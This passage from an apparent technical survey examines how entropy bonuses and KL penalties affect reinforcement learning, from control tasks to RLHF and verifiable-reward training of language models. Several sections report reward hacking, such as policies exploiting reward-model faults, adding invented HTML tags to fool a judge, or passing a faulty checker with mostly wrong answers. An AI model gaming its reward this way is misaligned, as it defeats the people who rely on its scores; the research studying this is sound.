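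The good settings formed an L on a map of the grid. The score depended mainly on τ where λ was small, and mainly on λ where τ was small. Every task needed some regularisation, but either kind could partly replace the other. A penalty for moving away from the previous policy need not lower the final reward, so in these tasks an agent could apparently get much of the benefit of regularisation without a permanent loss.

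Good settings were fairly rare. Kleuker and colleagues measured robustness as the share of weight pairs that reached a given threshold, averaged over all thresholds between 0.9 and 1. For an entropy bonus with a KL penalty, the average was 7.5%. That figure depends on the grid of weights, which covers several orders of magnitude. Each pair also had to work in all four tasks, although their rewards differ in scale, so tuning for a single task is probably easier.

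Other regularisers changed this share. With the entropy bonus kept, replacing the KL penalty with a divergence built from the largest action probability raised the share to 14%, while replacing the penalty with squared distance lowered the share to 0.8%. Keeping the KL penalty but replacing the entropy bonus with the squared-probability penalty from earlier sections gave 6.8%. Every combination had at least one setting that scored 0.95 or more, so the choice of regulariser affected how hard it was to find a good setting much more than how well the best setting scored.

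### How the good temperatures move with reward

Kleuker and colleagues rescaled CartPole so that its maximum return ranged from 5 to 1,000, to test whether good temperatures grow in proportion to the rewards, as they do at the soft optimum. The smallest values of τ and λ at which agents learned successfully grew roughly in proportion to the maximum return. At a maximum return of 1,000, the fitted lines give minimums of about 0.2 for τ and about 4.6 for λ.

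By the linear bound, regularisation bias can explain only part of the failure below that temperature. CartPole has two actions and normally gives a reward of 1 per step for 500 steps, so a maximum of 1,000 implies a reward of 2 per step. At τ = 0.2, the soft-optimal policy loses at most 0.2 · log 2, or about 0.14 per step, which is 7% of the reward. The bound is even smaller at lower temperatures, yet trained agents with a low λ fell at least 15% short of the maximum, so most of their loss came from failed training.

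Kleuker and colleagues also compared ways of changing the weights during training. The next table shows average scores for the best 1% and 10% of settings, with an entropy bonus and a KL penalty.

| Treatment of the temperature τ | λ constant: best 1% / best 10% | λ falling to zero: best 1% / best 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 0.92 |
| Falling linearly to zero | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.48 / 0.42 |
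| Tuned to a constant entropy target | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.76 / 0.68 |
| Tuned to a falling entropy target | 0.94 / 0.91 | 0.87 / 0.83 |

They conclude that λ should stay constant and that the treatment of τ matters little. The table supports a narrower version of this advice. Lowering λ did little harm if τ stayed constant, and lowering τ did no harm if λ stayed constant, but lowering both halved the score. Automatic tuning scored in between, perhaps because it can also push the temperature close to zero whenever the policy's entropy is above its target. These agents seem to have needed some regularisation until the end of training, which fits the L-shaped region.

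They advise searching for both weights in a range proportional to the maximum return, and keeping the weights constant unless there is evidence that a schedule helps. They limit these findings to small tasks and short training. An agent that trains for much longer may no longer need regularisation at the end, and a permanent entropy bonus would then only reduce its reward.

### Soft actor-critic and the mean action

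Soft actor-critic, introduced in 2018, provided early evidence of how random actions and reward scale affect performance. On a simulated four-legged robot, playing the mean of the trained policy generally earned more reward than sampling from it. Training was the same in both cases, so the difference is the reward lost by acting at random. The direction of this difference agrees with the quadratic model, in which sampling loses τ/2 per action dimension.

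The same experiments varied the reward scale with the entropy weight fixed, which is equivalent to varying the temperature. With small rewards, the policy stayed almost uniform and learned little. With large rewards, it learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and settled on a poor solution. The best scale differed between tasks, so later versions of the algorithm tune the temperature automatically.

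Theory predicts only the poor result at high temperatures. The poor result at low temperatures occurs because the agent stops exploring too early to reach the soft optimum.

### Tasks that require precise actions

Zhang and colleagues describe the kind of task in which an entropy bonus does the most harm. At several critical moments, only a narrow range of actions keeps the system under control. After a mistake, recovery is impossible and all actions are about equally bad. Soft values favour these failed states because acting at random there loses nothing further.

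Tests on a simulated quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, show that soft actor-critic can fail when control must be precise. In a simplified version, the agent controlled only the total thrust and forward tilt, and soft actor-critic quickly learned to follow a path. In the realistic version, the agent had to set all four rotor speeds. Soft actor-critic always failed at this, while PPO, which limits the size of each update and had no entropy bonus in these runs, succeeded. Under the quadratic model, in which small errors have small effects, going from two action dimensions to four would only double the loss. But a small error can send an unstable aircraft out of control.

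Soft actor-critic also did worse than PPO at driving a car along a curved track at high speed and at controlling a four-legged robot. These comparisons alone are weak evidence about entropy, because the two algorithms differ in many other ways, including how they reuse old data. The modified version of soft actor-critic is a better test. It switches from soft to plain values in states where the two differ strongly, which keeps the entropy bonus for the current action and removes only the bonuses for later actions.

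| Algorithm | Car | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, τ = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| Soft actor-critic, tuned temperature | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| Soft actor-critic, switching to plain values | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning, switching to plain values | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

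The entries are mean scores with standard deviations, and higher is better. Switching to plain values helped both algorithms in the two tasks that need precision and made little difference in Hopper, the one-legged robot. But scores vary widely between runs. If each entry covers five runs, as the learning curves do, the improvement for soft actor-critic is about 1.5 standard errors for the car and two for the quadrotor. The improvement appears in both precision tasks and with both algorithms, which is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

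Automatic tuning helped with the car but not with the quadrotor. It adjusts one temperature for all states, whereas these tasks need precision in some states and tolerate randomness in others. The table covers only one fixed temperature, so it doesn't show how much of the lost performance a lower temperature would have recovered.

Kleuker and colleagues tried a similar change in their small tasks, using plain values in the policy update while keeping the entropy bonus for the current action. The change had no noticeable effect. Value bias therefore doesn't harm every task, and theirs may lack the critical moments that occur in the car and quadrotor tasks.

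### Tasks where randomness makes training easier

In three other tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that soft actor-critic did better than PPO. In the clearest case, an agent must get past a wall to reach a goal. It earns reward for approaching the goal and 500 for reaching it, and loses 200 for hitting the wall. The PPO agent stopped just in front of the wall and stayed there. As training went on, its actions became less random, which made it even less likely to find a way around. The soft actor-critic agent moved towards the ends of the wall and got past.

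Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) show in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* that entropy can help even when data collection plays no part, although its benefit is usually attributed to the more varied data a random policy collects. Their agent started in a corner of a five-by-five grid with a larger reward in one corner and a smaller one in another. They computed the gradient exactly from the known dynamics, so there was no sampling error and the agent had no need to explore. About 25% of random starting policies still ended at the smaller reward, but none did when training included an entropy bonus that decayed over time.

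When a policy almost always heads for the smaller reward, small changes to its parameters hardly alter the expected reward, so the gradient is close to zero. The policies between this one and the better one earn even less. An entropy bonus makes the gradient larger in the flat region by raising the score of more random policies. In some cases, it also removes the dip, so the objective rises steadily towards the better policy.

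Ahmed and colleagues then trained simulated robots by drawing each action from a Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation σ, so that only the mean depended on the learned parameters. They evaluated every trained policy at σ = 0, so the scores exclude the reward lost by acting at random. In Hopper and Walker, policies trained with more noise ended with 2 to 8 times the reward of those trained at σ = 0.1. In HalfCheetah, final rewards were similar at all noise levels.

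In Hopper and Walker, the best learning rate at σ = 1 was ten times that at σ = 0.1. With little noise, the curvature of the objective fluctuated sharply during training, so a large step that was safe at one point could be harmful at the next. More noise averages the objective over a wider range of actions, which evens out these fluctuations. In HalfCheetah, noise changed the curvature very little, which is consistent with the small effect of noise on the final reward.

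At one poor solution for Hopper, the objective curved downwards along about 85% of random directions in parameter space when the policy noise σ was 0, as it would near a local peak. At σ = 1, the curvature exceeded measurement error in almost none of them. The objective also rose steadily along a straight line from this solution to a much better one, although an optimiser would still have to find that direction. The experiment had only five runs per setting, and because it fixed the noise instead of adding an entropy bonus, it doesn't measure the bias that soft values introduce.

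### Separating the loss at the optimum from the gain in training

Zhang and colleagues found tasks where entropy hurt, and Ahmed and colleagues found tasks where it helped. Both results can hold because regularisation affects a trained agent's reward in several ways. For an agent trained with regularisation and one trained without,

V^reg − V^plain = (V⋆ − V^plain) − (V⋆ − V^(π_τ)) − (V^(π_τ) − V^reg).

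The brackets on the right are, in order, how far plain training falls short of the best policy, the performance gap of the soft optimum, and how far regularised training falls short of the soft optimum. Theory about the cost of a temperature gives only the middle bracket. Ma's proof that an exact version of soft actor-critic reaches the soft optimum makes the last bracket zero, but a neural network trained for a limited time has no such guarantee. (That bracket can even be negative, because a partly trained agent may collect more reward than the soft-optimal policy.)

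Suppose the best policy earns 100 and the soft-optimal policy 93, while training reaches 90 with regularisation and 70 without. Training without regularisation falls 30 short of the best policy. Training with it falls only 10 short, 7 because the soft-optimal policy earns less than the best one and 3 because training doesn't reach the soft optimum. Regularisation therefore produces a net gain of 20 in the experiment, even though it still involves a loss of 7 at the optimum. That loss alone doesn't predict the effect of turning regularisation on.

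In a small enough task, value iteration can compute the soft optimum exactly, which shows how much return it loses relative to the true optimum. The rest of the difference in scores must then come from training. Larger tasks require indirect methods. Evaluating the same trained policy with and without its noise measures the return lost to random actions, but it misses any errors from soft values because they affect both scores. Switching to plain values while keeping the bonus for the current action tests for those errors. Lowering the temperature to zero late in training can remove the permanent loss from regularisation and keep its early benefit, if the agent no longer needs regularisation by then.

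Even with exact gradients, which remove sampling noise, the effect of regularisation depends on the training method. *On the Convergence of Policy in Unregularized Policy Mirror Descent* (2022) tested a randomly generated problem with 20 states and 100 actions, where the agent knew the dynamics exactly. At the same learning rates, adaptive regularisation did worse than no regularisation. Ahmed and colleagues also used exact gradients and found the opposite. Their agent started from random policies and followed the ordinary gradient with respect to its parameters, which nearly vanishes when a policy is almost deterministic. The mirror-descent agent started from the uniform policy and used a different kind of update. Ahmed and colleagues note that natural gradient methods, which are related to mirror descent, cope well with such flat regions, which leaves less for an entropy bonus to correct.

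*Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) uses Atari games to test the effect of removing the entropy terms from the policy's objective and the value estimates, separately and together. With both terms off, the standard version of soft actor-critic for discrete actions did badly after ten million steps, while several alternative policy objectives remained robust. Also with both terms off, taking ten optimisation steps per policy update instead of one markedly improved the alternatives and kept their policies more random, but did not improve the standard version in this way. At least in these games, a better policy update provided some of the entropy bonus's benefit without changing the optimum.

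## Measured cost in RLHF with a learned reward model

In the control tasks, agents trained on the reward the experimenters cared about. In RLHF, the reward model's score is only a proxy for the true reward. A KL penalty never raises that score at the optimum, but it can raise or lower the true reward.

### Why the sign is uncertain

Let r̂ be the proxy reward and t = 1/β, so that a larger t means a weaker penalty. As t grows, the soft-optimal policy raises each response's log-probability at a rate equal to the response's proxy reward minus the policy's average. For any property f of a response, it follows that

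d/dt E_π[f] = Cov_π(f, r̂).

If f is the proxy reward, the right side is a variance and can't be negative. If f is the true reward, the right side is the covariance between true and proxy reward over the policy's current responses. Weakening the penalty therefore raises true reward as long as responses with higher proxy reward tend to be better, and lowers it once they tend to be worse.

Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary response 90% of the time, a good response 9.9% of the time, and a response that exploits a fault in the reward model 0.1% of the time. The proxy rewards for these three responses are 0, 1 and 1.5, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and −1.

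| KL coefficient β | Proxy reward at the soft optimum | True reward at the soft optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | −0.20 |
| 0.05 | 1.50 | −0.99 |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.25 more than triples the true reward, but lowering it further to 0.1 eliminates the true reward. The proxy reward rises throughout.

Random noise in the reward model alone cannot cause this reversal. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus noise, and the noise is independent of the true reward under the reference policy. They remain independent at every β because exp(r̂/β) is the product of a factor for the true reward and a factor for the noise. The covariance between the proxy and the true reward then equals the variance of the true reward, so a stronger penalty never raises the true reward, however large the noise. A penalty can raise it only if the reward model's errors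 are systematic, so that particular kinds of bad response score high.

### A reward model in place of human judges

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true reward changes as a policy moves away from its reference. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels, then used PPO to train language models against the proxies. The proxy reward kept rising during training, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

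With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score closely followed

R(d) = d(a − b·log d),

where a and b are fitted constants and the starting policy scores 0. The first term is the square-root relation between reward and divergence from the earlier section on reference policies, and the second is the growing harm from the proxy's errors. The constant a was about the same for every size of reward model, while b fell steadily as the reward model grew. (The formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.)

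Setting the derivative to zero gives log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d⋆ = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold score is b·d⋆.

Dividing the curve by its peak removes both constants. If u = d/d⋆, the policy attains a fraction u(1 − log u) of the peak score.

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of the best true reward gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68% |
| 0.25 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 95% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 92% |
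| 4 | 61% |
| 7.4 | 0% |
| 10 | −48% |

Stopping before the peak loses a little true reward. A policy that stops at a quarter of the ideal KL divergence gets 85% of the possible gain, while one that continues to four times the ideal gets 61%. Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so these policies would have trained for about half and twice the ideal number of steps.

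The effect of a penalty on true reward therefore depends on where training would have ended without it. Suppose true reward peaks at a divergence of 40. If unpenalised training would have ended at 20, a penalty that holds the policy to 10 lowers the gain in true reward by a tenth of the maximum. If it would have ended at 160, the same penalty raises the gain by almost a quarter of the maximum, and any penalty that holds the policy between about 3 and 160 gives a higher true reward than no penalty.

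The peak's location is hard to predict because it depends exponentially on a/b. With a = 1, reducing b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a divergence of 20 to one of 106 and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1. A coefficient that suits one reward model may therefore stop training far too early with a better one. Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

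### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of these runs. In a separate set, they varied the KL coefficient, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence, but the gold score at a given divergence was the same whatever the coefficient, including zero. They describe the penalty's effect on the gold score as equivalent to early stopping.

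At a given divergence, the proxy score was higher with a penalty than without one. Theory predicts this, because the soft-optimal policy has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its divergence. The extra proxy reward brought no increase in true reward. Because the penalty widened the gap between the two scores, the paper's other experiments left it out.

The penalty is still useful despite this result. If training would otherwise run past the peak, early stopping prevents a loss of true reward, and a penalty does the same without anyone having to choose when to stop, because the policy settles. But choosing the coefficient well requires some measurement of true reward, just as choosing a stopping time does.

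Gao and colleagues warn that the finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default settings. PPO also limits the size of each update, which slows the drift from the starting policy even without an explicit penalty. Their runs without a penalty were therefore still restrained in a way that another algorithm's might not be. They don't know why PPO's limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty.

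Lowering the KL coefficient too far can also hurt performance in methods that skip the reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two related methods, which use the formula for the soft-optimal policy to train directly on human comparisons. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven KL coefficients for each method, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the coefficient was lowered and the KL divergence grew, win rates generally rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the divergence did about as well.

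With weak penalties, most models performed best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model declined soonest, and the largest declined little or not at all under one of the three methods.

### Frontiers of reward against KL

A frontier plots the best score at each KL divergence. Changing the KL coefficient moves a policy along the frontier, whereas a better method would achieve a higher score at the same KL divergence.

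*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) compares the frontiers of PPO and KLQ, a new algorithm that builds the KL penalty into its value estimates. KLQ defines a token's soft Q-value as β·log(π/ref) plus a learned state value, so fitting the Q-values to observed returns also updates the policy. The experiments used billion-parameter models trained on summarisation and single-turn dialogue, over a range of KL coefficients.

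The two frontiers were nearly the same on both tasks, and the differences looked mostly like noise. The scores didn't rise steadily with divergence, so at this scale the variation between runs obscured the penalty's cost in proxy reward. The frontiers also don't measure its cost in true reward, because the scores came from the reward model used in training.

GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's responses to PPO's in pairwise comparisons at every coefficient tested. If that preference is real, two methods with the same proxy reward at the same divergence can differ in quality. The evidence is weak, however, because each task had only 32 prompts and the confidence intervals were wide.

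*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* provides stronger evidence that divergence does not determine true reward. It reports training a half-billion-parameter model against one reward model and scoring it with a larger one that was not used in the policy updates. The table lists the point where each method's true reward peaked, averaged over five seeds. Rewards are gains over the starting model.

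| Method | KL divergence | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 27 | 2.35 | 1.20 |
| GRPO | 39 | 2.80 | 1.27 |
| Average of several reward models | 33 | 2.55 | 0.94 |
| Best worst-case reward | 33 | 2.55 | 0.79 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 32 | 2.53 | 1.43 |

The last three methods reached nearly the same divergence and proxy reward, but the best gained almost twice as much true reward as the worst. Gao and colleagues found a single curve because they varied only the coefficient of one algorithm. They also noted that best-of-N sampling reaches its peak at a much smaller divergence than reinforcement learning does, and advised against using KL to compare different methods.

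None of the methods in the table had an explicit KL penalty, so the comparison doesn't show how well a tuned penalty would have done.

### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues, whose argument that reward models are more accurate in flat regions came up in connection with reference resets, also tested a direct way to reach such regions. Gradient regularisation subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the gradient of expected proxy reward. A policy then does best where its proxy reward is high and small changes to its parameters hardly affect it. At each update, the algorithm

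1. computes the gradient from a batch of responses;
2. takes a tiny trial step along it and computes the gradient again on the same responses;
3. uses the difference between the two gradients to correct the real step.

In one setting, this lengthened a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds. The method has no reference policy to limit how far the model can move.

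In the main test with a learned reward model, Qwen 2.5 models were trained to follow instructions. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preference labels and also judged the trained models against reference responses. The entries are win rates.

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
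| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty raised the win rate here by 4 to 9 points over training without regularisation. Early stopping can't easily explain the gain, because Ackermann and colleagues used it with every method. This conflicts with the equivalence between the KL penalty and early stopping that Gao and colleagues found, or at least limits it to their setting. Part of the gain may come from tuning, however, because the penalised runs used the best of two to five coefficients, while the unregularised runs had no coefficient to tune.

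Gradient regularisation did better than the KL penalty at all three sizes. At the middle size, it beat the penalty by between 1.6 and 3.2 points in each of three runs of the whole process with different starting models and reward models. Resets came out ahead in the run with the most accurate reward model.

The advantage of gradient regularisation may not carry over to every task. On summarisation, with a separate reward model as the judge, a one-billion-parameter model reached 62.2% with a tuned KL penalty and 78.1% with resets. The best setting of gradient regularisation reached 58.4% on the same task, but that result comes from a few single-seed runs meant to test design choices and may not be comparable.

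Another experiment used the same task, solving grade-school mathematics problems, with different sources of reward. Either a rule or a small language model checked the answers. The language model saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

| Training | 0.5 billion, rule | 0.5 billion, judge | 1.5 billion, rule | 1.5 billion, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
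| No regularisation | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and the larger one's by almost nothing. With the judge, it raised the larger model's score by 54 points, while the smaller model's gain of 3.5 points is within the variation between seeds. Unregularised models had learned to exploit the judge's errors, for instance by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The coefficient was 0.05 throughout, carried over from other experiments without tuning, so a better choice might have reduced the loss or increased the gain.

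A reward model can also be wrong in a flat region, so gradient regularisation may steer the policy towards bad responses. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though they didn't see it happen.

### Does the penalty protect true reward?

The usual defence of the penalty, which Ziegler and colleagues already gave, is that it keeps the policy where the reward model's scores are valid. A standard inequality makes this precise. If e(y) is the size of the reward model's error on response y, then for every λ > 0,

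E_π[e] ≤ (1/λ) · ( KL(π‖ref) + log E_ref[exp(λe)] ).

So the average error under the trained policy is small if the divergence is small and large errors are rare enough under the reference. Suppose the reward model is exactly right on 99.9% of the reference's responses and wrong by 1 on the rest. With the best choice of λ, the bound allows an average error of about 0.04 at a divergence of 0.1 and 0.22 at a divergence of 1. At a divergence of 6.9, which is log 1,000, it allows an average error of 1, because the policy could then produce only the misjudged responses.

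The best policies in the robust-regret experiments had KL divergences of 27 or more from the reference. A policy that far away could consist entirely of responses that the reference gives once in 500 billion attempts, and no one can check a reward model on responses that rare. The inequality therefore guarantees almost nothing at such distances. If a penalty still helps, it is because training tends to find real improvements before it finds the reward model's faults.

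*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* argues that the KL penalty leaves the faulty proxy uncorrected and also suppresses valuable improvements. Its alternative assumes that the true rewards for a prompt's responses differ from the proxy rewards by at most δ in total. For any set of true rewards within that limit, a policy's regret is how far its expected reward falls short of the best policy's, and the method minimises the largest such regret. With three responses whose proxy rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and δ = 1, it gives them probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0. It hedges towards the response with the next-highest proxy reward, regardless of that response's probability under the reference policy.

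This argument assumes that the proxy's ranking of responses is informative and that someone can set δ sensibly. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sets δ by comparing proxy and true scores on a pilot sample, and raises it as the policy's KL divergence from the reference grows, citing the inequality above. The critics therefore accept that distance from the reference predicts error, but they prefer to hedge among high-scoring answers instead of pulling the policy back towards the reference.

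Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, make a more basic objection. They consider an automatic checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, giving a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest. Suppose one group of accepted answers is correct and another is wrong. If the first group were wrong and the second correct instead, the checker would give the same rewards and training would proceed identically. Any adjustment that makes the wrong answers rarer in one case therefore makes the correct answers rarer in the other. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference. It depends only on these two, which are also the same in both cases, so it can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without a loss of correct answers.

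The proof covers an idealised form of training with exact gradients and a fixed checker. More importantly, it concerns guarantees that must hold for every possible division of answers into correct and wrong. Defenders of the penalty claim less. They assume that the reference already favours good answers over exploits, which is outside knowledge that the proof excludes.

The soft-optimal policy keeps the reference policy's ratio between answers with equal rewards, so in this setting the share of errors among accepted answers is the same at every β. If the reference gives ten correct answers for each accepted error, so does the soft-optimal policy. Weakening the penalty therefore always increases correct answers at the optimum, so the penalty lowers true reward there. The penalty could still help during training, when the ratio can drift.

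The drift can be severe. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. The starting model had learned from a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the checker would accept and 40% answers that it would reject. After GRPO training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. If the starting mixture was the same for every prompt, a soft-optimal policy with a weak penalty would have kept correct answers and accepted wrong answers in equal proportion, so about half its answers would have been correct.

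Results from Rafailov and colleagues support the point about direction. The length of a response predicted the change in its log-probability during training better under strong penalties than under weak ones. The models that had moved least had put a larger share of their movement into length, a crude feature that reward models and human raters are known to favour.

Gradient regularisation is open to the same objection, because it too uses only the policy and the reward. In a simulated choice problem, Moya and colleagues found that accepted errors kept growing under it. Their correction uses audits, in which someone checks whether an accepted answer is correct. In the digit task, the model reached 95.2% correct with a quarter of the accepted answers audited and 97.2% with all of them audited.

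For learned reward models, the equivalent is to collect fresh labels as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues extend their curve to training in k rounds, with a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same across rounds and the distances d add up, the gold score gains an extra b·d·log k. Its peak is then k times as high and occurs at k times the distance, so two rounds would double the best attainable gold score at four times the KL divergence. They did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become too short.

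## Measured cost in language-model training with verifiable rewards

When a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0, the average reward is the share of correct answers, which is the figure people care about. There is no learned reward model whose faults a KL penalty could stop the policy from exploiting, so a lower score with the penalty is a real loss. The reward also has the same scale in every study, so a given KL coefficient β should set the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence in each.

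The measurement is still limited because checkers sometimes accept wrong answers. Moya and colleagues show that the penalty guarantees few such errors only if they are rare under the reference policy and the trained policy stays close to it. The published scores also come from new problems after limited training. As in the control tasks, the scores combine the loss at the soft optimum with the effect of the penalty on learning.

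### Training with and without the penalty

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 32 billion parameters on about 129,000 mathematics and reasoning problems, starting from base models with no fine-tuning. They used PPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With the 7-billion-parameter model, they compared training with a KL penalty subtracted from the reward, with a KL term added to the loss, and with neither. The model trained with neither had the best average score on two sets of mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science questions, and its responses grew longest. Both penalties slowed training. Removing the KL loss term also helped in a separate test with a Llama 3.1 model.

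They do not state the coefficients, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect, but its size can't be compared with a predicted loss. Their 32-billion-parameter model, trained without a penalty, scored 48.1% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. DeepSeek's model from the same base scored 47.0% after about ten times as many training steps. That comparison is weak evidence of the penalty's effect, because the two projects also used different algorithms and reward rules.

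In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) used two stages to train a 7-billion-parameter model that already wrote long chains of reasoning. The first stage used a KL coefficient of β = 0.001, with the starting model as the reference. For the second stage, they continued from the same checkpoint with β at either 0.001 or zero. With the penalty, the divergence from the reference fell rapidly towards zero, and the score on AIME 2024 barely improved once the policy was close to the reference again. They set β to zero for all their released models.

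Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) report a much smaller effect in *Self-Aligned Reward*, also at β = 0.001. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 500 steps with GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. They also tried two additions to the reward, one that favours shorter answers and another, the self-aligned reward, that favours answers whose probability under the model is much higher with the question than without it. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems. The model scored 41.5% before this training.

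| Reward | β = 0.001 | No penalty | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.37% | 53.97% | −0.60 |
| Correctness and brevity | 52.64% | 52.82% | −0.18 |
| Correctness and self-aligned reward | 54.13% | 53.31% | +0.82 |

The choice of questions in these test sets alone gives each average a standard error of about 0.4 points, and variation between training runs adds to this. None of the three differences is clearly more than noise. If the change of sign in the last row is real, a simple explanation is that the self-aligned reward is a proxy for quality, and without the penalty the model optimised it further, giving shorter answers that were less often correct.

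### Which recipes kept the penalty

After DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, many groups tried to reproduce it and published their methods. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025) sets out their training objectives side by side.

| Recipe | KL term |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (GRPO) | In the loss, towards a fixed reference |
| REINFORCE++ | In the reward, towards a fixed reference |
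| CPPO | In the loss, towards a fixed reference |
| Kimi k1.5 | In the loss, towards the previous policy |
| DAPO, VAPO, GPG | None |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | None |
| Skywork-OR1 | None |

The KL term in Kimi k1.5 limits each update without permanently lowering performance, because its reference policy moves with the policy being trained. The other groups that kept a KL term accepted, in principle, somewhat lower performance at the optimum.

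Practice remained divided in 2026. In May, Dymetman described GRPO with a KL penalty as the dominant algorithm for verifiable rewards, while noting criticism in other papers that the penalty is too conservative for long reasoning. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) also includes the penalty in the standard objective. Regardless of any gain in accuracy, dropping the penalty saves memory and computation, because training no longer requires storing the reference model or running it on every response.

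### Four ways to compute the penalty

The exact KL divergence between two language models is a sum over all possible responses, which is far too many to compute. Training programs estimate it from the responses the policy happens to write. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare the two most common estimators, K1 and K3. For each token, let ρ be the reference's probability of that token divided by the policy's. Then

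K1 = −log ρ, and K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

Both estimators equal the KL divergence on average, because ρ averages 1 over the policy's own choices. K3 is never negative and usually varies less, so many programmers prefer it.

A KL estimator with the right average can still push the policy in the wrong direction. Changing the policy's parameters changes both the estimate for each response and how often the policy writes that response. The correct gradient of the average estimate is the sum of these two effects. Subtracting the estimate from the reward captures only the change in frequency, while adding it to the loss captures only the change in the estimates.

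The change in the K1 estimates averages to zero, because a policy that raises some log-probabilities has to lower others. K1 therefore gives the correct gradient when it is used in the reward, but in the loss it only adds noise and applies no penalty on average.

The extra term in K3, ρ − 1, averages to zero, so its effects on the gradient through the loss and through the reward must cancel. Including only one of them leaves an error. Using K3 only in the loss gives the gradient of the forward divergence, KL(ref‖π), at each token. Using it only in the reward gives the correct gradient minus that forward gradient, so using K3 in both places restores the correct gradient.

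The next table gives the strength of the pull back towards the reference for a single choice between two tokens. The pull is measured on the log-odds of the first token, per unit of β, and negative numbers mean a push away from the reference.

| Form of the penalty | Reference 50%, policy 99% | Reference 1%, policy 50% |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward (correct) | 0.045 | 1.15 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
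| K3 in the reward | −0.44 | 0.66 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The negative entry comes from the second token, which has probability 0.5 under the reference and 0.01 under the policy. Its K3 estimate is about 45. Subtracting 45β from the reward whenever this token is sampled makes it rarer, although the penalty should make it more common. K1 for the same token is −3.9, so subtracting it increases the reward for sampling the token.

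GRPO normally uses K3 in the loss. Its gradient is about eleven times as large as that of the correct penalty in the first column and less than half as large in the second, so no change of β makes the two penalties equivalent. Dymetman describes GRPO as optimising the KL-penalised objective, but its usual gradient does so only approximately, when the policy is close to the reference. Two papers that report β = 0.001 have therefore applied different penalties if one used K3 in the loss and the other used K1 in the reward.

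### Scores at four strengths of penalty

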